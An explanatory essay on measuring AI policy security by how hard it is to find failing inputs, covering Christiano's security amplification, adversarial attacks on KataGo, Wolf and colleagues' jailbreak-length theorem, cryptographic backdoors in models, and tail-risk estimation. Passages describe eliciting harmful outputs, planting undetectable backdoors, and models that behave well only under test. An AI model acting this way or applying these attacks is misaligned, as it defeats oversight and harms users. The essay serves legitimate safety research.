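# Defining a policy's security by the cost of finding inputs on which it fails

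## Policies, inputs and rare failures

A policy is a rule for deciding what to do. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which systems learn by trial and error, but it applies to anything that takes an input and returns an output. A Go program, for example, takes a board position and returns a move, and a chatbot takes a message and returns a reply. A policy can work well on almost every input and still fail on a few, and anyone who wants it to fail will search for those few. A policy's security is its resistance to such a search. Researchers measure security in several ways that do not agree with each other. In 2016, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want them to do), proposed measuring it by how difficult it is to find an input on which the policy behaves badly.

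### Inputs, failures and attackers

*Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to reinforcement learning divides policies into deterministic and stochastic ones. A deterministic policy always returns the same action a in a given state s, written a = μ(s). A stochastic policy gives each possible action a probability and draws one at random, written a ~ π(·|s). Chatbots are usually stochastic, so the same question can get different replies. Both kinds of policy are determined by their parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Training changes these parameters, but they normally stay fixed afterward, so every user interacts with the same policy.

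A stochastic policy may fail on an input in one sample and not in the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore use a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one output sampled in reply shows a given behaviour. They found that a query the model usually refuses can still produce harmful instructions if someone samples enough replies. A failing input therefore has to mean one on which the policy behaves badly with a probability above a stated threshold, such as one in a hundred or one in a million. This definition also requires deciding which outputs count as bad, which is itself a hard problem.

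An attacker is anyone who picks inputs to make the policy fail. What attackers can achieve depends on what they may see, know and spend, so security researchers first specify this in an attacker model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it queries and see the answers. Gray-box attackers fall in between. For example, one might know the architecture but not the parameters. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical because they need only the interface that every user has. It says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

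### Why a good average says little

Developers usually test a policy by sampling inputs and counting the failures. Jones and colleagues put these samples at hundreds to thousands of queries, for models that go on to process billions of queries a day. If a model fails on one query in a million, a test of 1,000 queries will find no failures 999 times in 1,000, but at a billion queries a day the model will fail about 1,000 times a day.

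Their remedy is to forecast rare failures from near misses. They measure the elicitation probability of each test query, keep the ten highest, and extend the trend. The highest probability p expected among n queries grows with n so that −log(−log p) is roughly linear in log n. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. This is a good result, but the method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and the simulated misusers did not adapt to the model's answers. Someone who studies each refusal and then tries something else is drawing from a different distribution.

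Inputs chosen by an adversary can be enormously more likely to cause a failure than inputs that arrive by chance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a fictional dialogue in which Coral, a computer security professional, explains her trade to a philanthropist. She imagines a computer that takes one kilobyte of input at a time, which allows 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. She supposes that a googol of them, 10¹⁰⁰, make the computer misbehave. A googol is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, yet an input chosen without regard to whether it causes misbehavior has only one chance in 10²³⁰⁰ of doing so. At a billion such inputs a second, none will cause misbehavior before the universe ends. An intelligent adversary who understands the system may still find one that does. Coral says the adversary matters less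 than the optimization, meaning any systematic force that selects for the states in which the system goes wrong.

AI systems face two kinds of search for their failures. People deliberately look for ways to make deployed models fail, and when developers train one model on scores from another, the training process searches for outputs that the scoring model wrongly rates highly. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the nonprofit FAR.AI, adds that this second search may involve nothing more sophisticated than gradient descent, the routine procedure that adjusts a network's parameters step by step.

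Go illustrates this well because each player makes half the moves that lead to the positions the other faces. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. With less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. The adversary plays Go poorly enough that amateurs beat it, but it steers the game into positions that KataGo misjudges, typically ones where KataGo lets it capture a large ring of stones. One might have expected KataGo's training against itself to expose such weaknesses. Its developer has since trained it on positions from attacks of this kind, with partial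 success. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), new adversaries won 65% of their games against one of the hardened versions and 56% against a later one that searched far more deeply before each move.

### A policy with one bad code

In a hypothetical example, every message to a policy contains a code of 40 bits (zeros or ones). The policy does something harmful whenever the code has one particular value, and it answers all other messages properly. There are 2⁴⁰ possible codes, or about 1.1 trillion.

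In ordinary use, with a billion messages a day and a random code in each, the policy fails on average about once every three years, because only one of the 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible codes triggers the failure. The probability of at least one failure in n messages is 1 − (1 − 2⁻⁴⁰)ⁿ, or 28% for a year's traffic. A developer who tests the policy on 1,000 random messages before release has less than one chance in a billion of finding the failure. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues would not find it either, because every code except the one that triggers it has an elicitation probability of exactly zero, leaving no near misses to extrapolate from.

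An attacker who can only send messages, at 1,000 a second, would need 1.1 billion seconds, or almost 35 years, to try every possible code. On average, the attacker would find the right one halfway through, after about 17 years. (An attacker who keeps no record and guesses afresh each time would need the full 35 years on average.) These times depend heavily on how many tries a second the interface allows. At a million tries a second, the 17-year average falls to six days. If the developer limits the attacker to one try a second, the average rises to more than 17,000 years, with no change to the policy.

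An attacker who can inspect the program has an easier job. If the program compares each incoming code with a stored value, the attacker can find that value in a few minutes. Software testers automated this kind of inspection long ago. In *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing*, Godefroid, Levin and Molnar give the example of a program that behaves differently only when a 32-bit input equals 10. A random input has one chance in 2³², about 4.3 billion, of triggering that behavior. Their method runs the program once on some other input, records the comparison, and solves for an input that would reverse the result, so the second run triggers the behavior. On real Windows software, their tool found a critical flaw that extensive random testing had missed.

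Reading the program does not always help the attacker, though. In the MIRI dialogue, Coral's answer to the theft of password files is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. Suppose the toy policy stores the bad code this way too. It behaves as before on all 1.1 trillion codes, so it still fails on only one and its failure rate is the same. But an attacker who opens the program no longer finds the code and must go back to guessing, at best on her own machines. A 40-bit code would not withstand this for long (at a billion guesses a second, trying every code takes 18 minutes), but a longer secret would.

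*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how a dishonest trainer can use a digital signature scheme to add hidden failures to any machine learning model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only query the model and doesn't have the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which it behaves differently from the original.

The remaining attacker has been told the code and needs only one try. If she knows nothing else about the system, she is still a black-box attacker in NIST's classification, which ranks attackers by their knowledge of the system and not by whether they know the code.

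The toy is harder to attack than most real policies in one respect, because a wrong code gives the guesser no hint of how close it came. The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo began with random play and at first lost nearly every game, but it could learn something from its losses, and it practised on weaker versions of KataGo before it met the strongest one. When a policy's behaviour worsens gradually as inputs approach a failure, a searcher can find the failure through small improvements, and its rarity protects the policy much less than 17 years of blind guessing would suggest. Learned policies do have an advantage over the toy, because their parameters are long lists of numbers that seldom contain anything an attacker could read off in minutes.

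### Three standards

How secure the toy policy is depends on who, if anyone, is trying to break it. With no attacker, it fails once every three years. Different attackers would need 17 years, a few minutes or a single try to make it fail. Giving a single verdict requires choosing among three competing standards.

The strictest definition requires that no failing input exist. The toy policy does not meet it, and neither would a version with a 4,000-bit code, although nobody would ever guess that code.

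Another definition requires that failing inputs be rare. One states a distribution, draws inputs from it and measures how often the policy fails. The toy policy does very well on this measure, with one failure in 1.1 trillion. Its measured failure rate stays the same after someone posts the code on the internet, unless whoever specified the distribution changes it.

Christiano's standard requires that failing inputs be hard to find. It is the only one of the three standards that distinguishes the program with readable code from the program with hashed code. Applying it to either program requires specifying who is searching for failing inputs, with what access and for how long.

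## Christiano's definition of security as the difficulty of finding a bad input

In a blog post on 26 October 2016, Christiano, then a doctoral student in learning theory, defined the security of a policy as the difficulty of finding an input on which it behaves badly. He needed the definition for a plan to train AI systems on human judgment, and that plan explains most of the choices he made.

### Weaknesses inherited from people

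Developers often train a model to imitate people or to produce answers that people approve of. But human judgment goes wrong on some inputs. Christiano mentions trickery, threats, and bugs in the software that collects the judgments, and he allows for stranger cases like the image in the novel *Snow Crash* that damages viewers' brains. Experience in computer security suggests that complicated systems usually have many vulnerabilities, and he expects the same of people.

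A model trained on such judgments inherits their weaknesses. If an argument can persuade a human judge to make a terrible decision, it can probably do the same to a model that imitates the judge well. Training a model to win approval makes this worse, because strong optimization tends to find the cases where the judge is unreasonable. If some bizarre message makes people approve of anything, sending it is an efficient way to get a high score.

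Adding judges does not help when they all share the same weakness. In a later essay, *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he wants to destroy the world. A large group of copies of him can cope with this because two copies are very unlikely to have the urge at the same time. But if a clever argument can persuade one copy to sabotage the group, it will persuade every copy that sees it. He uses "reliability amplification" to mean making chance failures rarer, and "security amplification" to mean making a policy harder to attack.

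### Amplification and distillation

Security amplification starts from a policy A and uses it, along with any other available tools, to build a significantly more secure policy A⁺. A⁺ may be much slower than A. In Christiano's example, A runs in a second and A⁺ takes a day. Developers then train a fast model to reproduce what A⁺ does, a step called distillation, and use that model as A in the next round. Without distillation, a second round that relied on A⁺ as heavily as the first relied on A would take 86,400 days, or about 237 years, since a day has 86,400 seconds.

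Developers first train a model on a person's judgment, then amplify the model's security, train another model on the result, and repeat. Christiano wants each round only to leave fewer of the person's weaknesses in the model, so the models need not become more capable.

Christiano says that security amplification leaves other weaknesses in place. Training can introduce flaws that no human ever had, and a model may be unable to represent a secure policy. The blind spot that Wang and colleagues exploited in KataGo is probably one of these weaknesses, since KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. The models also still need oversight during training, because distillation is safe only if the overseer understands what the new model is doing.

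If the plan worked, developers would get more secure models that they could also safely optimize against. Suppose a developer wants to search through billions of candidate plans and have a trusted model pick the best. The search is likely to find a plan that the model wrongly rates highly, and this becomes more likely as it covers more candidates. The developer therefore needs to know how much searching it would take to find such a plan, which Christiano's definition measures and a failure rate on random plans does not.

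### What the terms mean

Christiano defines "secure" in one of several clarifications he attaches to the problem of security amplification. He does not specify whether the difficulty of finding a bad input is measured in time, money, computing power or skill.

Christiano admits that "behaves badly" is vague. In practice he would let each domain have its own definition, but roughly he means that the policy fails to do even approximately what people want. A clumsy translation or a wrong date would not count as a failure, but deliberately mistranslating a contract to cheat the user would. Because minor errors don't count, the standard is easier to meet.

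"More secure" is ambiguous because difficulty is not a single number. Christiano compares it with "more capable", which is ambiguous in the same way because a person can get better at chess and worse at French. He thinks capability amplification requires showing that capability can increase in every direction, but for security he asks only that some notion of difficulty increase significantly. Under this much weaker requirement, a new policy can count as more secure even if some attackers find it as easy to break as the old one.

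"Significantly more secure" means that each round should multiply the attacker's work. If a policy initially takes an hour to break and each round adds an hour, breaking it takes 31 hours after thirty rounds. If each round doubles the time instead, breaking it takes about a billion hours, or more than 120,000 years. Christiano wants very high security after a realistic number of rounds, so only doubling is useful to him. He does not prove that any procedure achieves it.

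Finally, he thinks amplification probably works only on a policy that is already fairly secure. If random inputs often make the policy fail, a system built from copies of it will keep running into failures even when no one is searching for them. Amplifying reliability also requires a good enough starting policy, since a majority vote helps only when most voters are usually right.

Christiano believes that people are secure enough to start with, in the sense that other people cannot reliably exploit a careful person. *Universality and security amplification* supports this with a rough calculation. A tester who wrote one query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten testers would produce 2 million. He suspects that even a little deliberate selection would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling, so a year of this work would be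 equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion random queries. He would be surprised if such a search found an attack on a careful, well-briefed person. He feels fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random queries contain no attack, quite unsafe assuming it of 10³⁰, and unsure where between the two the assumption becomes unsafe. These figures are intuitions, and he cites no actual search of this kind.

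Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, is much more pessimistic about human security in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He expects that a system much smarter than its human judges, if trained to make them signal approval, would learn to hack them, because people "are not secure systems". The two views are compatible as stated, since Christiano's 2016 claim was about human attackers, and a person who is hard for humans to exploit may still be easy for a far more intelligent system to exploit.

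### Why difficulty and not frequency

Christiano thinks the difficulty of finding a bad input is a more meaningful measure of security than the number of bad inputs in a random sample. The reason he gives is that if finding a bad input is exponentially difficult, nobody will encounter one in practice.

Christiano's definition has a further advantage that he doesn't mention. It covers accidental failures as well as deliberate attacks, because drawing inputs at random is itself an easy way to search. If a policy failed on one ordinary message in a thousand, anyone could find a failure by sending a few thousand ordinary messages. So a policy whose failures are hard to find by any method cannot fail often in everyday use. Measuring only how often a policy fails would miss deliberate attacks, because a policy can fail rarely in everyday use and still have failures that are easy to find, as the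 toy policy with a readable code showed.

A failure rate also depends on the distribution of inputs, and training changes that distribution. Each round of Christiano's plan gives the models new kinds of input, some produced by other models under heavy optimization. A failure rate measured in the first round is therefore weak evidence of the rate in the tenth.

In an exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, Christiano stated the goal a little differently: the policy should do well, with high probability, on any input distribution that is sufficiently easy to sample from. This version still uses probability but no longer relies on a single fixed distribution. Christiano presented the difficulty of finding bad inputs as the right way to make precise the idea that they are sparse, so he evidently saw the two formulations as closely related.

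### How strong an attacker

The exchange with Dai took place shortly before the post appeared and was mostly about the attacker. Dai approved of thinking like a security engineer but hoped that controlling AI would not literally require robustness to adversarial inputs. Christiano replied that this depends on how one models the attacker. He would be happy with a system that withstood any attacker no smarter than the best AI anyone could make with the available computing resources.

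He argues for this limit on the grounds that nobody can do better. A powerful enough attacker can always compromise a computer by breaking into the building where it sits. He found it easy to believe that an attacker much smarter than the system could always do something comparable through its inputs, even if the system was secure in a fairly strong sense. In his view, ordinary security flaws are so bad because attackers can use them without being much smarter than the defender. His limit rules out such flaws without requiring the defender to do the impossible.

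Dai did not see how the limit would make the problem any easier. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system: proving that it is secure, or finding its flaws before attackers do. A proof needs an exact statement of what the attacker can do. Cryptographers can state their limit as a number of computing steps, but nobody knows how to work out how clever an AI a given number of steps could produce. Dai thought it would be very hard to define Christiano's attacker formally, and just as hard to use the definition in a proof.

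He thought the other method would fail even against attackers slightly smarter than the defenders, since they would find flaws the defenders had missed. Christiano answered that adversarial training was the only viable candidate. In adversarial training, a red team (people or programs that attack the system) looks for failures, and developers train the system not to repeat them. Dai objected that any red team finds the flaws that suit its particular abilities, and that another AI built with the same computing resources might have different abilities and find kinds of flaws the red team never considered. He also doubted that the human judge in this scheme would recognize every catastrophe.

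Later evidence favours Dai's view of red teams. New adversaries beat KataGo in most of their games even after its developer had trained it on positions from earlier attacks. KataGo is only one program playing one game, but Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, so the conditions for a defender were close to ideal.

Dai's objection weakens the hope of proving that a policy satisfies the definition more than it weakens the definition itself. People can sensibly want a bridge to survive the worst storm of the century without knowing how strong that storm will be. But an engineer eventually has to pick a wind speed, and Christiano's limit on the attacker provides no comparable figure. He then described amplification to Dai as a different route to robustness. He acknowledged that his argument for it did not use the assumption that the attacker is not too powerful, so the limit serves only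 to describe the goal.

### Meta-execution and the magic phrase

In 2016 Christiano proposed meta-execution, in which many copies of a policy process an input together and no copy sees all of it. He explains it with a policy that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, a copy that receives a sentence containing the phrase sees only a pointer to a list of characters. The copies break the list into words, and a separate copy reads each word and answers questions about it. Other copies then assemble a description of the meaning, such as "the assertion that X has property Y", with pointers in place of X and Y. The group could then understand the sentence without any copy reading the phrase. To cause a failure, an attacker has to engineer an input that makes the copies write the phrase to each other. The copies can make this harder by treating the input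 with suspicion and choosing their own wording partly at random.

The copies do all this without knowing that the phrase is dangerous, which is essential to the scheme. Christiano does not count a policy becoming clever enough to discover its own flaw and work around it as security amplification. The amplified policy has to resist attackers smarter than its builders, so the method must fix flaws that nobody on the defending side has found. But he would give up if the policy failed on a phrase as common as "one more", because the copies could hardly avoid it.

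Some flaws might survive any number of rounds. Christiano's example is an argument that is wrong but very convincing. Breaking the argument into steps and judging each one separately may expose the trick. But an attacker might construct an argument that still convinces the judge when he examines a summary of his own reasoning, and then a summary of that summary. Attacking the policy could then never become harder than finding this one argument. Christiano was unsure whether to call it a flaw. If a person still endorses an argument after inspecting his own reasoning at every level, it is hard to say why the argument is a trick.

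Christiano acknowledged that he had little evidence for meta-execution. He had experimented with it in a programming project the previous summer and came away more optimistic. He also warned that even if meta-execution worked, it would be hard to tell whether it made anything more secure.

### Putting a number on difficulty

*Universality and security amplification* states the hope more mathematically. Christiano imagines choosing a query at random by any strategy that is not actively malicious, and writes µ(Q) for the probability of choosing the query Q. The complexity of Q is k(Q) = −log µ(Q), so rarer queries are more complex. In base 2, a query that turns up once in 10⁸ draws has a complexity of about 27 bits, and one that turns up once in 10³⁰ draws has about 100.

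The copies break each query into simpler ones until they reach questions too simple to break down further. Suppose the simplest attack that works on one copy is more complex than any of those basic questions. No single copy then receives a whole query as complex as that attack, because the group splits it into pieces too simple to be attacks. The simplest attack on the group must therefore be more complex than the simplest attack on one copy, and building a group out of groups increases the required complexity again.

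This works only if the pieces are simpler than the whole. Half the time, Christiano's random procedure picks a query, breaks it into N pieces and returns one of them. A question like "when did this happen?" can come from a query about the causes of the Great Depression or from one about the effects of the Spanish flu, so its probability adds up over all the queries that could have produced it. A piece is guaranteed to be simpler than the original query if someone who saw only the piece could not guess the original with a probability above 1/(2N). With 16 pieces the limit is 1 in 32, so each piece must leave out about five bits of information about the original.

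Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition and expected someone to improve on it. One weakness is that k measures how rarely a query would turn up by chance, regardless of what the attacker knows. The toy policy's bad code has the same complexity whether the program stores it in readable form or as a hash. The measure therefore reflects the difficulty of searching blindly and loses the distinction that made difficulty attractive.

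### Why meta-execution could not work alone

Christiano later added a note to the 2016 post. He wrote that he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but it had become clear that meta-execution on its own cannot work. He did not explain why.

*Universality and security amplification* gives a likely reason, which Christiano credits to Dai. Some human skills can't be broken into smaller pieces. A translator may have learned French from thousands of examples and be unable to explain how she translates, so the only way to use her knowledge is to show her whole sentences, which meta-execution forbids. Christiano proposed to break tasks down anyway and accept the loss, which after enough rounds could leave a system that can't translate French and recommends a dictionary instead. He called the result an impoverished overseer, one able to answer only the billion most common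 queries, and hoped that enough copies of it could still work out anything important by reasoning.

Dai thought the loss would extend beyond translation. Corrigibility, the disposition to help users and keep them in control, may also rest on knowledge that people cannot put into words. A system that learned it in small, safe pieces would be too literal and would misread requests without noticing. Learning it in large pieces would bring back the risk of corruption that the small pieces were meant to prevent. He saw no clear way for a system to learn corrigibility safely.

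When Christiano offered a prize for criticisms of his approach, one commenter challenged its claim to security. Copies that pass messages and pointers to one another can, in principle, carry out any computation. An attacker might therefore find an input that makes the group run a program of the attacker's choosing, even though no single copy sees anything that would corrupt it. The commenter doubted that anyone could build a group useful enough for general questions without also making it able to carry out any computation. William Saunders added that one might accept this risk and hope that such inputs are hard to find, but copies that each see very little are also badly placed to notice that something is wrong. Meta-execution might therefore make the whole system less safe even if it makes each copy safer.

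This objection is strong because it uses Christiano's own measure. He needs each round to make dangerous inputs harder to find, and the commenter gives a reason why limiting what each copy sees might do the opposite. The objection does not show that these inputs are easy to find, and Christiano never needed them to be absent.

Yudkowsky made a related point about alignment in general. If good people operated a computer by hand, following rules they did not understand, their goodness would not affect what the computer did. Christiano agreed that trustworthy parts could add up to an untrustworthy whole. He thought the disagreement was about whether people can break difficult thinking into small pieces without losing anything important, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

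### What became of the idea

Christiano's later work kept amplification but gave less prominence to security. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) used amplification to train models on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly, by combining solutions to easier subproblems. Their stated aim was better training on hard tasks, not resistance to attack. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano then asked whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, and whether such a team can be better informed than any simpler computation. Those questions grew out of the impoverished overseer, but they concern what the system can understand rather than how hard it is to attack.

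In April 2024 Dai asked, in a comment on the 2016 post, why people so rarely discussed security amplification and meta-execution any more. He had searched LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, and found one passing reference in three years. He wondered whether researchers had stopped thinking the problem important, had run out of ideas, or were too few to cover every approach. He thought the method amounted to building a bureaucracy out of many well-behaved agents, which would not necessarily behave well itself. This objection to the method does not apply to the definition, because researchers can ask how hard it is to find a bad input for any policy, amplified or not.

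## Two rival standards: no failing input, or very few

Dai asked Christiano how anyone could describe an attacker precisely enough to prove that a policy resists it. Two rival standards don't need such a description. The first requires that a policy have no failing input, so it doesn't matter who is searching. The second allows failing inputs if they are rare, and a tester can measure how often they occur without considering attackers. There is a strong case for each in some settings, and the choice between these standards and Christiano's depends on where a policy's inputs come from.

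### Proving that nothing can go wrong

Unlike a search that checks inputs one at a time, a proof can cover infinitely many at once. For example, suppose a network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and returns max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂). Neither x₁ + x₂ nor x₁ − x₂ can exceed 2, so the output cannot exceed 4. If an output above 5 counts as a failure, the network never fails.

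The bound of 4 is loose, because h₁ and h₂ cannot both equal 2 on the same input. The largest possible output is 2. If any output above 3 counted as a failure, the bound of 4 would not be enough to prove the network safe. Splitting the problem into two cases tightens the bound. When x₂ is zero or more, h₂ is at most 1, and when x₂ is zero or less, h₁ is at most 1. In both cases the output cannot exceed 3, so the network is safe under the stricter rule too. The leading verification programs also pass bounds through the network layer by layer and split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. Each further split can double the number of cases, so large networks are hard to verify.

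A finished proof holds against an attacker of any intelligence, even one with full knowledge of the network and unlimited time, as long as the attacker can only choose inputs from the set the proof covers. It also covers kinds of failure that no defender has thought of, which was Dai's worry about red teams.

### How far verification reaches

Researchers compare verification programs in an annual competition. A typical problem consists of a handwritten-digit classifier, one image, a small number ε and a time limit. The program must determine whether any image that differs from the original by at most ε gets a different label. It earns ten points for a correct proof or a real counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. When programs disagree, the one reporting a failure has to produce the failing input.

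Seven programs completed the 2025 competition, which had 25 sets of problems, and α,β-CROWN won. At least four teams entered a set named after VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million parameters, though entering does not mean they solved its problems. A proof of this kind covers small changes to one picture at a time. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) still call neural network verification an open problem after six years of these competitions.

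One entrant, a program called NNV, includes a second method that handles large networks better but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Network size is therefore already pushing verifiers from proving that no input fails towards showing that very few do. Inputs and failures are also harder to define for language. For a picture, "within ε of the original" defines a precise set of inputs, and a changed label is a precise failure. Nobody has a comparable formula for all the messages a chatbot might receive, or for all the replies that would do harm.

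Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending such guarantees to AI systems that act in the world. They ask for a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects mathematically, and a world model, which does the same for how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier must produce an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Proving that a system never harms anyone, for example, would require formal definitions of harm and causation and a model that predicts which actions lead to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that neither term is easy to define. They want the world model to include every relevant future effect and, where feasible, to err on the cautious side.

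They compare the present state of AI to early civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. They argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to supply this kind of assurance themselves. They would accept a proof for all inputs, but also a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation or, in harder cases, an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computation.

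This proposal depends entirely on the world model. A proof that a chatbot never harms anyone would have to assume something about how people react to what it writes, and an attacker could look for cases where that assumption is wrong. The proof would still be valid for the model, but the model would differ slightly from the real world.

### Wolf's theorem on language models

For language models there is also an argument that the strictest standard is out of reach in principle. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a probability distribution P over text. They score each sentence for some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). Then they write the model as a mixture:

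P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is an ill-behaved source of text, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved source before any prompt. This mixture is plausible because developers train these models on text from both polite and abusive writers. Training a model to behave well reduces α.

A prompt changes the weights on the two sources. The odds on P₋, the ill-behaved source, start at α/(1 − α), and a prompt s multiplies them by P₋(s)/P₊(s). If P₋ is more likely than P₊ to have produced the prompt, the model becomes more likely to continue as P₋ would.

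The theorem needs α to be greater than zero, however small. It also assumes that P₋ keeps behaving badly after every possible prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ. Finally, P₋ must stay distinguishable from P₊, which means that each new sentence drawn from P₋ adds on average more than β to the logarithm of the ratio P₋(s)/P₊(s). Under these assumptions, for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and the prompt needs no more than this many sentences:

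(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Wolf and colleagues estimated from experiments on Meta's Llama models that log(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. At the cautious end, with log(1/α) = 30, the ill-behaved source has a weight of about one in ten trillion. With ε = 0.1, the formula then gives seven sentences for β = 5 and two for β = 20. If further training made the bad behaviour another million times rarer, the sum would grow by log(10⁶), or 13.8, which adds fewer than three sentences when β is 5.

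Other defences also add little to the length of prompt an attacker needs. Picking the best of n replies adds (log n)/β sentences, or about 1.4 for a thousand replies when β is 5. A fixed instruction at the start of every conversation raises the required length in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's own good replies count as evidence for P₊, so the user has to write more.

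Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on the chat model Llama 2 13B. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so they trained a copy to show the bad behaviour and used it as a substitute. When they gave the original model text from the copy, its behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, close to what the formula predicted.

The theorem requires more than a finite probability of bad behaviour, although Wolf and colleagues summarize it as covering any behaviour that has one. For example, a model might ignore its prompt and, before each sentence, make an offensive remark with a probability of one in a billion. No prompt could make the remark more likely. The theorem would not apply, because no part of this model keeps behaving badly once it has started. Whether real models contain persistent ill-behaved parts is an empirical question, which Wolf and colleagues leave to further work.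 They also note that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a model, and a method that removed the behaviour entirely would make α zero.

No model that fits the assumptions meets the strictest standard. The theorem is also a reason not to use rarity as a substitute for difficulty, because making the behaviour a million times rarer hardly lengthens the prompt needed to elicit it. A short prompt could still be hard to find among the enormous number of possible prompts. But under a further assumption about how much the two sources vary, Wolf and colleagues prove that most sufficiently long samples from P₋ elicit the behaviour, so an attacker with a good approximation of P₋ would hardly need to search.

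### Why an unsuccessful search proves little

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, makes the most developed case for the rarity standard in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. The essay starts from a weakness in adversarial training, which trains a model on the failures that testers find. The space of inputs is far too large to search thoroughly, so this training cannot give confidence that no catastrophic input remains.

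Any red team has the blind spots that Dai described, and attackers may spend more than the testers did. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Protection against one search method also tends to carry over poorly to others, so a search that finds no failures is mainly evidence of protection against that method.

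A model that recognizes tests is the worst case. It could behave well until it sees something testers cannot create, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that nobody has solved yet. The testers could not trigger the failure even if they knew what to look for.

The Alignment Research Center proposes estimating the probability of failure without finding a failing input. It treats a red team as a random but clever process for generating inputs, and asks how likely that process is to produce a catastrophic input, even if it never has. Suppose a detector flags an action as catastrophic only when 20 internal measurements are all too high at once. If each is too high one time in 100, and they are independent, the probability of a flag is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Sampling would not realistically reveal such an event, but its probability can still be estimated. Developers could then train the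 model to lower the estimate.

An estimate of the failure rate can make sense even when nobody can tell whether a failing input exists. Suppose a function fails when it returns 1, and is equally likely to return 0 on all N possible inputs or to return 1 on exactly one of them. If it is computationally hard to tell these two cases apart, proving that no failing input exists is infeasible, but 1/(2N) is a reasonable estimate of the failure rate.

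The independence assumption can fail badly. In one of the centre's examples, a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes it again in the next layer, and checks whether the two answers agree, which they always do. A method that models each layer separately treats the answers as independent coin flips and puts the probability of agreement at 50%. The centre regards its layer-by-layer approach as fundamentally flawed, partly for this reason.

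In general, accurate estimation is also at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. The centre hopes that rough estimates will be enough, because a model that sometimes fails on purpose should do so far more often than one that could only fail by accident. But it acknowledged that its methods had not beaten those that look for actual examples of failure.

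### Tests with known answers

Testing such methods requires knowing the true probabilities, which Wu and Hilton (2024) found by brute force in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random Spanish word fragments. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output. They ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs of each kind and picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, too few for random sampling to give a useful estimate.

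Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution altered to make the rare event more common, then corrects for the change. If the altered distribution makes an input 1,000 times likelier, each success with that input is weighted by 1/1,000. These methods have to find real inputs that trigger the event.

A third method, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's internal state just before the final step for n random inputs and splits each state into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, which need not correspond to any input that someone could type.

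Both importance sampling methods did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than a simple bell-curve fit. The bell-curve fit was barely better than guessing the same number every time. The methods that looked for examples therefore beat those that didn't, a disappointing result for the centre's programme. Wu and Hilton point out that the order could reverse elsewhere. If a model returned a one-way hash of its input, such as SHA-256, nobody could feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but estimating the probability of that output would be easy because the hash behaves like a random number.

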